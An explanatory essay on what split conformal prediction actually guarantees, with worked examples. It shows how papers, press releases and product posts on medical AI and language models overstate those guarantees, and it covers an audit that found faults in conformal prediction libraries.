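# Overstated guarantees in conformal prediction for language models and medicine

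## What split conformal prediction proves

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model to produce a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The user picks a rate, say 90%, and the method sizes the sets so that, on average, at least that share of them contain the correct answer. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the earliest form in 1998. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, a simpler version that is now more common (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2026).

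Split conformal prediction is attractive because its proof assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data, so it applies equally to a linear regression and a large language model. In the lecture slides *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, Tibshirani (2022) put the number of new machine-learning papers on the method since 2020 in the thousands, and researchers have since applied it to chatbots' free-text answers and to medical questions. The theorem is short, and its proof needs only counting. Most of what can go wrong with a claim based on the theorem is visible in that proof.

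### The procedure

A convenient example comes from *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026), in which two open-weight language models answered multiple-choice medical exam questions and gave each option a probability.

Split conformal prediction starts after the model is trained. The user chooses a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input, according to the model. Mariya's score is one minus the model's probability for the option, so an option with probability 0.9 scores 0.1.

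The user then takes a calibration set of n labelled examples that were not used in training. For each example, the user computes the score of the correct answer, whether or not the model preferred it. These n scores measure how badly correct answers tend to fit.

The user then sorts the list from smallest to largest and picks a tolerated error rate α, which makes 1 − α the target level. The threshold is the score at rank

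k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If k comes out larger than n, the calibration set is too small for the target, and the threshold is infinite by convention.

For a new question, every option whose score is at or below the threshold goes into the prediction set.

Suppose there are ten calibration questions, and the correct options have these scores:

0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.58, 0.71, 0.93

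On the last of these questions the model was badly wrong and gave the correct option a probability of only 0.07. For a target level of 80% the rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, and the ninth score is 0.71. Now a new question arrives, and the model gives options A to D the probabilities 0.52, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.48, 0.69, 0.88 and 0.95, so the set contains A and B. Raising the target level enlarges the set:

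| Target level | Rank k | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 0.71 | A, B |
| 90% | 10 | 0.93 | A, B, C |
| 95% | 11 | infinite | A, B, C, D |

At 95%, the method returns every option, because that target requires at least nineteen calibration examples and there are only ten. At 80%, the set can be empty. If the model spreads its probability almost evenly, say 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, every option scores above the 0.71 threshold and is excluded.

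### Why the coverage holds

The one assumption about the data is exchangeability. A sequence of random cases is exchangeable if no reordering changes its joint distribution. Informally, the cases are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite pool of records.

The proof assumes that the ten calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable. The new question's correct option also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. The same fixed rule produces all eleven scores, so they are exchangeable too. Ignoring ties for now, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks, as Tibshirani illustrates. The chance that it is among the nine smallest is 9/11, or about 82%.

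The correct option's score is among the nine smallest of all eleven exactly when it is no larger than 0.71, the ninth smallest of the ten calibration scores. The prediction set includes the correct option under the same condition, so it does so with probability 9/11, a little above the 80% target.

With n calibration cases the same count gives k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how k was chosen. Writing X for the input, Y for its correct answer and C for the prediction set, the theorem reads

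P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call the probability on the left marginal coverage. When no scores are tied, it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), and ties can only increase it.

Without the "+ 1" in the rank, a user who wants 80% coverage would take the eighth of ten scores, and the same count then gives 8/11, or 73%. Holding the calibration set out of training matters just as much. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so their scores are lower than those of new cases, and a threshold taken from them gives too little coverage.

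The proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate. A poor model produces larger sets, as Mariya's results show. Averaged over repeated random divisions of the data, coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. On the English questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct option 56% of the time, and its 90% sets held about 2.5 of the four options. On the Arabic questions, the other model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, was right 31% of the time. Its 90% sets held 89% of the options on average, compared with the 90% that random selection would need for the same coverage, and two thirds of the questions got a set containing every option.

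Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that ignores the data, returning the set of all possible answers with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. This procedure has exactly the required coverage, so a coverage figure without a set size is no evidence that a system can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What the probability averages over

The probability P in the theorem is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. If we repeated the entire procedure many times, each time collecting a fresh calibration set, computing a new threshold, and testing it on one new patient, the prediction set would contain the correct answer in at least 90% of the repetitions.

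A hospital calibrates only once and applies the same threshold to every later patient, so its realized coverage (the long-run rate for that one system) is somewhat above or below the theorem's average, depending on which calibration cases it drew.

A conformal guarantee can hold overall even if the predictions are wrong for every patient in some group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. A doctor uses age, family history and symptoms to predict a range for how far a drug will lower each new patient's blood pressure. Conformal prediction guarantees that these ranges are right with 95% probability, averaged over everyone who might walk into the clinic. If patients under 25 make up 4% of that population, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right 95% of the time overall, provided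 they are right for 99% of the older patients.

A short inequality in the same paper limits how high the error rate can be within a group of patients. If the overall error rate is α and the group makes up a share δ of all patients, the group's error rate can be as high as α/δ, but no higher. At a 95% target, the error rate can therefore reach 10% in a group containing half of all patients, and 50% in a group containing a tenth. For any group smaller than a twentieth, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection.

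Ideally, a method would guarantee coverage for each patient, given that patient's age and symptoms. Without further assumptions about the population, no method can usefully guarantee this for continuous features. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that any method providing such a guarantee for every possible population must return intervals of infinite expected length. They then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Running the ordinary method at 99.5% meets this requirement but gives very wide intervals, and their main theorem shows that no method does essentially better. Naming a few groups in advance and computing a separate threshold for each from its own calibration cases does guarantee coverage on average within each named group. This requires enough labelled cases in every group.

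The theorem's 90% guarantee is an average over prediction sets of all sizes, with no separate guarantee for each size. When a system shows a doctor a 90% prediction set for a particular patient, 90% is therefore not the probability that the set contains the right answer given what the doctor can see, even if the set contains only one answer.

### From fixed options to free text: sets of sampled answers

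Unlike a multiple-choice question, which has four or five candidates to score, a free-text question has more possible answers than any computer could list. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes two ways researchers have worked around this: build a set from answers the model generates, or take one answer and delete its unreliable parts.

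In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024) build a set of answers by sampling from the model. Their procedure keeps each answer unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already kept. It stops when the estimated confidence in the whole set passes a threshold, or after twenty draws in their experiments. Calibration sets the cut-offs for quality, similarity and stopping.

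Free text rarely has a single correct wording, so the event that the guarantee covers also changes. An "admission function" marks each answer as acceptable or not, and the set succeeds if it contains at least one acceptable answer. In the paper's example, a model drafts three reports on a chest X-ray. The first wrongly reports edema and the second wrongly reports congestion, but a set containing all three counts as a success because the third is acceptable.

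Quach and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the finished system succeeds on at least a share 1 − ε of new prompts. This guarantee differs slightly from marginal coverage because it has separate levels for confidence and success rate. To obtain it, they test many combinations of cut-offs statistically and keep only those that pass. This method requires independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

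Other work keeps the plain theorem. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), the score of a prompt is the lowest score among its correct sampled answers. That reduces each prompt to one number. The rank argument then runs as before and gives

P(at least one answer in C(Xₙ₊₁) is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

When a question has four fixed options, an infinite threshold returns all four, so the correct answer is always included. When the candidates are sampled from a language model, the correct answer may not be among them. If the model produced twenty wrong answers, keeping all twenty does not help. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples "matchability" and shows that coverage cannot exceed it. If matchability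 is 40%, a 90% target is unattainable at any threshold. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) expresses the same limit as a minimum error rate, below which the guarantee has no meaning.

Azizi avoids this problem by calibrating only on questions whose pool contains a correct answer. The theorem then holds for future questions of that kind. A user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which questions those are, although Azizi also trains a classifier to predict from the question whether its pool contains a correct answer. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, average coverage was 65% overall and 74% among the questions the classifier selected.

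### Claim filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove low-confidence claims from a single answer, which makes it less specific but more likely to be correct. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. In the version that worked best, they sampled five more answers to the same prompt and counted how many contained the claim. They then delete every claim whose score does not exceed a threshold, and a language model merges the remaining claims back into prose.

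To calibrate the threshold, people check the claims in n example answers against a reference. The natural score for each answer is the highest confidence among its false claims, because the threshold must be at least that high to remove them all. For example, if an answer has five claims with confidence values 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, and the claims at 0.60 and 0.20 are false, its score is 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 removes both false claims, but it also removes the true claim at 0.50.

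The threshold is again the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. By the rank argument, a new answer's score falls at or below it with probability at least 1 − α. When that happens, every claim that survives has a higher confidence than the answer's most confident false claim, so none of the survivors is false. Writing F(Xₙ₊₁) for the claims that remain, the guarantee, in the form that *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) gives it, is

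P(every claim c in F(Xₙ₊₁) is factual) ≥ 1 − α.

For the merged text to inherit this, the merging step must neither add nor drop a claim, and Mohri and Hashimoto assume as much.

The probability 1 − α applies to whole answers. At a 90% target, up to one answer in ten may contain a false claim, and the theorem doesn't limit how many false claims such an answer contains. An empty answer counts as correct because it claims nothing, so a filter that deleted every claim would satisfy the formula.

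Mohri and Hashimoto's filter did better than that. They tested it on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand. On short biographies, where GPT-4 invented a lot, the filter raised the share of answers without a false claim from between 25% and 30% to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. It cut one three-sentence biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his dates, nationality, home region and political activism. The shortened version is still useful, but it leaves out his work as a historian.

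### What the theorem takes as given

All of these results depend on four inputs that the mathematics cannot supply.

The theorem requires the calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. It does not establish that last year's patients resemble next year's.

The system must be fixed before calibration, including the score and, for a language model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the step that splits an answer into claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of someone who has two trained models, keeps the one with smaller errors on the calibration set, and then calibrates on that same set. The coverage guarantee no longer holds, even though the data are still exchangeable.

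The correctness labels must be trustworthy. Mohri and Hashimoto state that their theorem holds for any definition of a supported claim, whether experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker apply it. The theorem therefore bounds the rate of agreement with whoever or whatever labelled the claims.

The 1 − α guarantee applies only to the event chosen for calibration. That event might be that the correct option is in the set, that at least one sampled report is acceptable, or that no false claim remains. A clinician may care about a different event, such as whether the answer mentions the dangerous diagnosis.

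## Compare the wording of the claim with the theorem

The first check on a conformal claim is to compare it with the theorem. In the example below, a hospital calibrates a diagnostic model at a 95% target. The first row gives what the theorem proves, and each later row makes one further change.

| Change | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| None | If future patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients, the set contains the recorded diagnosis at least 95% of the time, averaged over calibration sets and patients. |
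| The condition disappears | The set contains the recorded diagnosis at least 95% of the time, averaged over calibration sets and patients. |
| The average becomes a promise about each case | For every patient, there is at least a 95% chance that the set contains the diagnosis. |
| The set becomes an answer | For every patient, there is at least a 95% chance that the diagnosis is correct. |
| The error rate becomes a verdict | The system diagnoses patients safely. |

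Each sentence sounds like a plainer version of the one above it, but none of them follows from it.

### An average becomes a promise about each patient

In their 2023 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues complain that developers tune medical AI for accuracy across a population, and that a tool which is accurate on average can't reliably answer a patient who asks "Are you sure?" They propose conformal prediction as the remedy and say it turns a heuristic, population-level notion of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

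This wording confuses a guarantee about the population with one about the individual patient. When a model gives a patient a 95% probability of migraine, the number is about that patient, but it may be badly wrong. Calibration produces a reliable number by pooling many patients, and that number is the average rate at which the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis. The guarantee therefore applies to the population, and the probability for an individual patient is still as heuristic as before.

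Banerji and colleagues also write that the list of diagnoses will be long if the model is over-confident. Calibration corrects for over-confidence only in aggregate, by raising one threshold for all patients. Suppose the threshold is 0.71, as in the earlier worked example, and the model gives migraine 0.97 and a brain haemorrhage 0.01. The set then contains only migraine, even if the patient has a haemorrhage. So a doctor can't tell from the length of the list whether the model's confidence is justified.

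The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, used this commentary as the leading example of a misconception. Hullman accepted the motivation but objected that conformal prediction doesn't supply what the commentary called for, because "relaxed" forms of per-patient coverage exist, but "no truly personalized quantification of uncertainty". Replying to a reader, Hullman explained that people think the probability applies to a particular patient because the method uses information about that patient to build the patient's set. Hullman accepted the reader's phrasing, that a model asked for 90% confidence cannot classify a certain case, as long as nobody reads the 90% as the probability of a label for that case.

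Elsewhere the commentary comes closer to the theorem. "Subject to some general assumptions", it says, the shortlist "is guaranteed to contain the patient's true diagnosis" at a level the clinician picks, such as 95%. This wording keeps the level and at least hints at a condition. But the same sentence also says this holds "regardless of the properties of the data", which can't be right as written, because the theorem assumes exchangeability, which is a property of the data.

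The University of Southampton's press release, *Unlocking the clinical potential of AI* (2023), omits both the assumptions and the level. It describes conformal prediction as giving "a better understanding of uncertainty for each patient" and a list of "personalised possible diagnoses". It also omits the word "guaranteed", so its claim is vaguer than the commentary's and not obviously stronger, but it still presents the mistaken per-patient reading to the public.

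Several of the same people later gave a more accurate account. In the abstract of *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025), Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues still argue that high-stakes systems need rigorous personalized assessments of uncertainty, but they add that the statistical frameworks for this "are currently incomplete".

The same slip can occur in notation, where it is harder to spot. TRUECAM is software that wraps around an AI model for reading digitised slides of lung tissue. The model tells two subtypes of lung cancer apart, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and TRUECAM adds conformal prediction along with filters for unsuitable images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, write the guarantee in a form equivalent to

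P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁) ≥ 1 − α.

The vertical bar and the symbol after it mean "given this patient's slides". Read literally, the formula is a guarantee for each patient, which no method can usefully provide without further assumptions. According to the line below it, the probability is over the data and the new case together, which is the ordinary average. The formula is therefore probably a notation error rather than a false belief, but anyone who copies it without the explanation will be stating a false theorem.

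### A set that contains the answer becomes a correct answer

TRUECAM chooses between only two subtypes, so a set that names both gives the pathologist no information, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as an abstention. If the slide shows one of the two cancers, that set always contains the right subtype, so every such abstention counts as a success for coverage. The theorem limits the share of all patients whose set misses the true subtype. A pathologist looking at a definite answer instead wants to know how often definite answers are wrong.

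Zhang and colleagues report the error rate both among all patients and among definite answers. At a 99% target, a version of the system without its filter for ambiguous image regions made about one error per hundred patients, which matches the target. But 1.9% of its definite answers were wrong, nearly twice the tolerated rate. This doesn't violate the theorem, which only limits the error rate among all patients.

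This is because the system gave few definite answers at that target. It gave a single correct subtype for about six more patients than a rival method did, an increase of 23.4%, which implies roughly 32 such patients out of 89. By the subgroup inequality in the previous section, if a system gives a definite answer to a share s of patients, up to α/s of those answers can be wrong. With α at 1% and definite answers for about a third of patients, up to about 3% of those answers can be wrong.

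The 99% figure is coverage that includes abstentions, so it would be a mistake to repeat it as the accuracy of the diagnoses. That doesn't make the result a poor one, since without conformal prediction the same model was wrong for about one patient in eight.

*Monitoring LLM Uncertainty in Financial Services on AWS*, a post by Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, overstates the guarantee by calling a case "certain" when the prediction set holds only one option. In the post's demonstration, a language model answers multiple-choice questions on econometrics, marketing, management and sociology. The system returns the answer automatically in one-option cases and sends cases with more options to a person for review.

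The calibrated threshold was 0.85, so an option stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives one option 0.58 and the other three 0.14 each, only the first stays in the set, and the system labels the prediction certain. In AWS's three test batches, the "certain" answers were right between 91.7% and 94.1% of the time, so the label did little harm there. But the 90% coverage target didn't guarantee that accuracy for "certain" answers, for the same reason as in TRUECAM.

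### TrustGate: one number and a different guarantee

TrustGate is open-source software for deciding whether an AI system is ready to release. Cohorte's product post, *How We Certify AI Reliability With One Number*, says that TrustGate "certifies the reliability of any AI endpoint" with "one number and one guarantee". An endpoint is an address to which programs send requests. The sample output reads "your AI's top answer is correct for 98.0% of questions" and describes this as the highest confidence with a formal guarantee.

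The theory is in Mouzouni (2026), *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*. The method samples several answers to each question from the system, say ten, groups those that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by frequency. The score for each labelled calibration question is the rank of the first acceptable answer, so a score of 1 means that the most frequent answer was acceptable.

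The one number, called the reliability level, is

(number of calibration questions with score 1) / (n + 1).

For example, if the most frequent answer is right on all of 50 calibration questions, the reliability level is 50/51, or 98.0%.

TrustGate's reliability level is the measured accuracy of the most frequent answer, very slightly reduced. This is sensible to measure, but the conformal theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem applies to a target that the user fixes in advance, whereas TrustGate computes the target from the calibration scores. In the paper's November 2026 revision, Mouzouni states that the reliability level is a point estimate and "not a lower bound", and that a single calibration set overstates the true accuracy about half the time.

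For users who need a floor, Mouzouni computes a separate 95% lower confidence bound. Across the paper's benchmarks and models, this bound is 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the reliability level. In the example with 50 perfect answers, it would be 94.2%. The sample output in Cohorte's post, which predates the revision, doesn't include this bound.

The paper does prove a guarantee for the deployed system, but about a different event. To handle questions where none of the sampled answers is acceptable, Mouzouni ends every ranking with an extra item that means "none of the sampled answers". The threshold determines how far down the ranking the set extends. If the set reaches the extra item, it carries a warning flag.

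Suppose ten samples give B seven times and C three times. The ranking is B, C, flag, so a threshold of 2 gives the set of B and C, and a threshold of 3 adds the flag. If all ten samples are B, the ranking is B, flag, and a threshold of 2 already includes the flag.

Mouzouni calls the resulting theorem "coverage-or-abstain". With probability at least 1 − α, one of two things happens:

- the set contains an acceptable answer;
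- the samples contained no acceptable answer, and the set carries the flag.

The theorem therefore limits silent misses, the cases in which the set has neither an acceptable answer nor a flag. This is useful, but much weaker than a guarantee that "your AI's top answer is correct". A system that never gives a correct answer can satisfy the theorem by raising the flag often enough. As the example shows, once the threshold is 2 or more, every unanimous question gets a flag, including those that are easy for the system. Mouzouni concedes in the abstract that the guarantee is weak for individual items in that case.

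The theorem does hold for "any AI endpoint", however bad, but the evidence that TrustGate gives useful results comes only from experiments on single-turn question answering. The paper's title refers to "AI Agents", a term many readers will associate with systems that carry out long tasks, but Mouzouni uses "agent" for any system that answers queries.

### The condition disappears

Cohorte's post opens with a complaint about ordinary testing. It says the worst failures are plausible but false answers, and systems that do well only on the kind of question the team has just tried. TrustGate is supposed to solve this problem, but Mouzouni's guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and later ones are exchangeable, so it too covers only new questions of the kind already tested. The paper lists system updates and hand-picked question sets among the things that can break this assumption,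 which the post never mentions.

AWS does better, but in one place it claims the guarantee without meeting its condition. The post explains that calibration and production data must come from the same distribution, and that standard conformal prediction "is no longer valid" when inputs drift. In the demonstration, AWS set aside the 40 questions on which the model was least confident, divided the rest at random between calibration and testing, and then added those 40 to the last of three test batches. Coverage in that batch was 92.2%, and AWS concluded that "the conformal guarantee is maintained".

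The post's own explanation implies that no guarantee applied to that batch. The calibration set contained none of the hardest questions and the batch contained all of them, so the two were not exchangeable. The 92.2% is an encouraging observation about one batch, but a result of 85% would have been equally consistent with the theorem.

### A bounded error rate becomes "trustworthy", "safe" or "aligned"

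Zhang and colleagues describe TRUECAM in their abstract as "designed to ensure both data and model trustworthiness". In their definition, data trustworthiness requires that new slides resemble the training material and that the system can exclude ambiguous regions. Model trustworthiness requires that the true label falls in the prediction set in a specified proportion of cases. By this second definition, a system calibrated to a 60% target is as trustworthy as one calibrated to 99%.

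In August 2026 the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) announced that *Nature Biomedical Engineering* had published the work, which by then extended to breast, brain and kidney cancers and to a task with 46 classes. PolyU (2026) says the framework "ensures both data and model trustworthiness" and lays a foundation for "the safe application of pathology AI". The announcement drops the words "designed to" and the definitions, which leaves readers with the everyday meaning of trustworthiness.

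The same release describes conformal prediction as a way "to keep the diagnostic error rates within an acceptable range". But the user chooses α, and the theorem doesn't establish that the chosen error rate is acceptable. If α is 0.05, someone still has to argue that missing the right subtype for one patient in twenty is tolerable when the subtype guides treatment.

Calling the system "safe" would require evidence about what happens to patients. The 2025 preprint has none, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test the system with pathologists making the final decision, they write that the effect of those decisions on patient outcomes "remains unclear", and they call for such evaluation before clinical use. PolyU's own summary of the evidence refers to "computational experiments". Laying a foundation for safe use is a weaker claim than being safe, but the release does not indicate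 how much work remains.

A paper's title can also suggest more than its theorem proves. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) studies systems that answer a question when they seem confident and otherwise decline. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system's behaviour fits what its developers or users intend, but in this paper an answer is aligned if it matches a reference answer. On one benchmark, that means choosing the right option. On the other, which has free-text trivia questions, it means scoring at least 0.6 for sentence similarity to the reference.

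The guarantee itself is a useful one. It bounds the error rate among the answers that the system actually gives, which is what a pathologist would want from TRUECAM. It takes the form

P(no threshold found, or error rate among given answers ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the tolerated chance that calibration goes wrong.

The "or" matters because a split also counts as a success when the method returns no threshold. At a 5% target, one model on the multiple-choice benchmark obtained a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. The other 86 splits count as successes.

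The theorem behind the word "provable" may be sound, but it doesn't cover the algorithm that Dong and Shinnou print. The proof covers a list of K thresholds fixed before anyone sees the calibration results, each tested at the stricter level δ/K. The printed algorithm tries every uncertainty score in the calibration data at the full level δ and keeps the largest that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which checks candidates in a set order and stops at the first failure, but their printed algorithm doesn't stop at failures. They partly acknowledge the mismatch, noting that strict theory requires a grid fixed in advance.

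*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* uses "factuality" to mean only that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer.

### Three more misconceptions, one of them about the critics

Hullman's post lists four misconceptions found in papers on conformal prediction for medical decisions. The *Nature Medicine* commentary illustrates one of them, individualized uncertainty.

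The nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate label fits according to the model. Some papers instead describe it as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect that the patient comes from a different population. Zhang and colleagues come close to this misreading when they write that conformity reflects how similar a new data point is to the training data, but the score they define is one minus the model's probability for a label. A model that was never trained on bladder cancer can still give a bladder cancer slide a high probability for lung adenocarcinoma, and therefore a low score. Their system needs a separate detector for such slides. With the detector off and half the patients having cancers from outside the lung, coverage fell to 48% against a 95% target.

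Hullman also warns against assuming that newer methods can handle changes in the population without extra requirements. Each method needs some knowledge of the change. The approach of Gibbs and colleagues, which Hullman thinks assumes the least, still requires the user to choose a class of functions that covers the shifts of concern. AWS and Mouzouni both recommend reweighting the calibration scores after a shift, which requires the user to know or estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

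The last misconception is that of some sceptics, who treat a limit of the simplest conformal method as a limit of every conformal method. They point out that conformal sets can be unreliable for subgroups or after a distribution shift, but they have shown this only for the split method with a single threshold. Other versions guarantee coverage within each class or within groups named in advance, and Hullman objects to "blanket statements that write off entire classes of approaches".

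*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs* is a good example of a stronger guarantee. The user chooses some features of a prompt, such as its topic or difficulty, and the method fits a threshold that varies with them. Coverage then holds on average over all prompts and under any reweighting of the prompts by a non-negative linear combination of the features. If one feature indicates whether a prompt belongs to a group, such as long mathematics questions, coverage holds on average within that group. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, a single threshold gave too little coverage on hard prompts and too much on easy ones, while the fitted threshold kept coverage close to the target at every level.

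This is still not a guarantee for each prompt. The paper also uses "conditional" in two ways. The theorem above conditions on features of the prompt. The "generalization certificate" in the title comes from another theorem, also labelled conditional coverage, which conditions on the calibration data and averages over prompts. It certifies a particular calibrated system with high probability, but requires further assumptions, including one about how smoothly the scores are distributed.

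### How far "guarantee" can be defended

In statistics, "guarantee" is an accepted term for an inequality proved under stated assumptions. A specialist who reads "coverage guarantee" can fill in the rest, and insisting on the full statement every time would be tedious. The authors are also generally open about assuming exchangeability. Dong and Shinnou put "Under exchangeability" in their abstract. Mouzouni gives it in the introduction as the one assumption on which the guarantee rests. Zhang and colleagues state it in their methods and add in their overview that it "might not hold true in the real-world setting".

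The evidence here also doesn't show that overstatement is the norm. Hullman drew the list of misconceptions from reading papers but didn't count how many contained each error, so the list shows only that these misconceptions occur in print.

The defence is weaker for press releases and product pages, whose readers can't be expected to know the term or look up a methods section. AWS explains in one sentence near the top of its post that "guarantee" refers to a mathematical property and is "not a product warranty or service commitment". It adds further down that coverage is an average over all inputs, and that a lender who needs the same reliability for high-risk and low-risk applicants should use a group-based version. These explanations are short, though they didn't prevent the later slip about the batch of hard questions.

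To tell shorthand from overstatement, we can restore the missing condition and check whether the sentence becomes true. The commentary's claim that a shortlist "is guaranteed to contain" the diagnosis at 95% confidence mostly passes this test. It matches the theorem if we add that the patients must be exchangeable and that the 95% is an average, and delete the phrase about the properties of the data.

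Even if exchangeability holds, the theorem doesn't support "uncertainty for each individual", because it guarantees coverage on average, not for any one person. Cohorte's 98.0% isn't guaranteed either, because it is an estimate and may be too high even with perfectly exchangeable questions. Exchangeable patients and a coverage target met exactly wouldn't establish that TRUECAM is safe, because its safety depends in large part on what pathologists do with the answers.

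## Check what coverage averaged over random splits shows

Papers on conformal prediction usually support the theorem with an experiment. The researchers shuffle one labelled dataset, calibrate on part of it and measure coverage on the rest. They repeat this with new shuffles, often between 100 and 2,000 times, and report the average coverage.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, used this protocol to study LLM judges, which are language models that assess other models' answers. Each judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. SCOPE lets the judge decline when it is unsure, and is designed to keep the error rate among the verdicts it gives at or below α. Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks of human preferences and randomly split each sample in half 1,000 times. With α set at 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and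 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks.

Twelve results are within 0.3 points of the target mostly because of the shuffling, so they are weaker evidence that the method will work in use than they seem.

### Shuffling creates exchangeability

When a researcher randomly assigns cases to the calibration and test sets, the theorem's exchangeability condition holds, whatever the cases are and wherever they came from.

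Average coverage over random splits depends little on the data. If we add an eleventh question, whose correct option scores 0.60, to the ten calibration questions from the earlier worked example, there are eleven ways to hold out one question and calibrate on the other ten. At an 80% target, the threshold is the ninth smallest of the ten calibration scores. The held-out question is a miss only if its score is one of the two largest of the eleven, 0.71 or 0.93. Average coverage over the eleven splits is 9/11, or 82%, and would be the same for any eleven distinct scores.

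The same argument works for a dataset of any size. Coverage on the test part, averaged over all possible splits, is k/(n + 1), as in the theorem's proof, or higher if scores are tied. A researcher could replace the answer key with random letters and still get 90% average coverage at a 90% target, though the prediction sets would be much larger. Mariya's averages, which were close to their targets, were therefore also close to numbers that anyone could have calculated before running a model.

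SCOPE controls an error rate instead of coverage, so its average has no such simple formula. But its calibration rule picks the largest threshold that keeps the error within the allowed limit, with a small correction for the finite sample. On shuffled data, the average error should therefore be just under the target, as it was.

Coverage averaged over random splits does not carry over to deployment, because future patients are not randomly mixed with the calibration patients. As in the earlier example of the patients under 25, a system can reach its target in the shuffled test and still miss the correct answer for every patient from one small, unusual clinic. If that clinic then adopted the system with the same threshold, coverage there would be zero.

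The set sizes in coverage methods do depend on the model, as does the share of comparisons on which the judge gives a verdict in SCOPE. At the 10% target, that share ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on one benchmark to 98% for a larger judge on another. These shares are the informative part of the SCOPE results, because a judge that answers a quarter of the time is much less useful than one that nearly always answers.

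### The average is a good test of the code

Because the theorem fixes average coverage in advance, measuring it is useful for finding bugs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2023) recommend this check in *Conformal Prediction*. The user averages coverage over many trials and compares the result with a simulation of what correct code would give. If the two disagree, the implementation probably has a bug.

Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, used this check to audit thirteen software packages for conformal prediction. Most of the tests used synthetic data with independent draws, so the guarantee had to hold and any shortfall had to come from the code. Manokhin found about thirty faults, fifteen of which lowered coverage or set a risk bound too low without any error or warning. The same paper presents Manokhin's own competing package, but the repository includes scripts that reproduce the faults. The basic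 split-conformal routines of the four main libraries met their target in every coverage test.

Some of the faults were large. By default, two forecasting packages calibrate on only two past errors, too few for any valid finite 90% interval. They still return a finite interval, which covers about 63% of outcomes. In TorchCP, a library for neural networks, the language model module scales its scores twice during calibration but only once during prediction. In tests with synthetic scores, the module's risk exceeded the limit in 25.5% of calibrations, though the method allows this in at most 5%.

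The audit also shows that a test for leaving out the "+ 1" correction should use small calibration sets. Without the correction, an ordinary 90% quantile gives roughly 83% coverage with 10 calibration cases and 88% with 50. By Manokhin's formula, it gives 89.9% with 1,000, a gap that few readers would notice in a table.

The test should also call the software the way its users will. In PUNCC, another of the audited libraries, two classification options cap the size of a prediction set at the number of cases in the call. Coverage was 89% with five cases per call, but 45% with one case per call, which is how a clinic might use it. Running the whole test set in a single call would not reveal this fault.

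But shuffled data can't expose every bug. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its level after each outcome to guarantee a long-run error rate even when the data drift. Two libraries restrict that adjustment in a way that breaks the guarantee. On independent data, Manokhin measured an error rate of 10.1% with the restriction and 10.0% without it. On three drifting sequences, one of the libraries had error rates of 14%, 20% and 33% at a 10% target.

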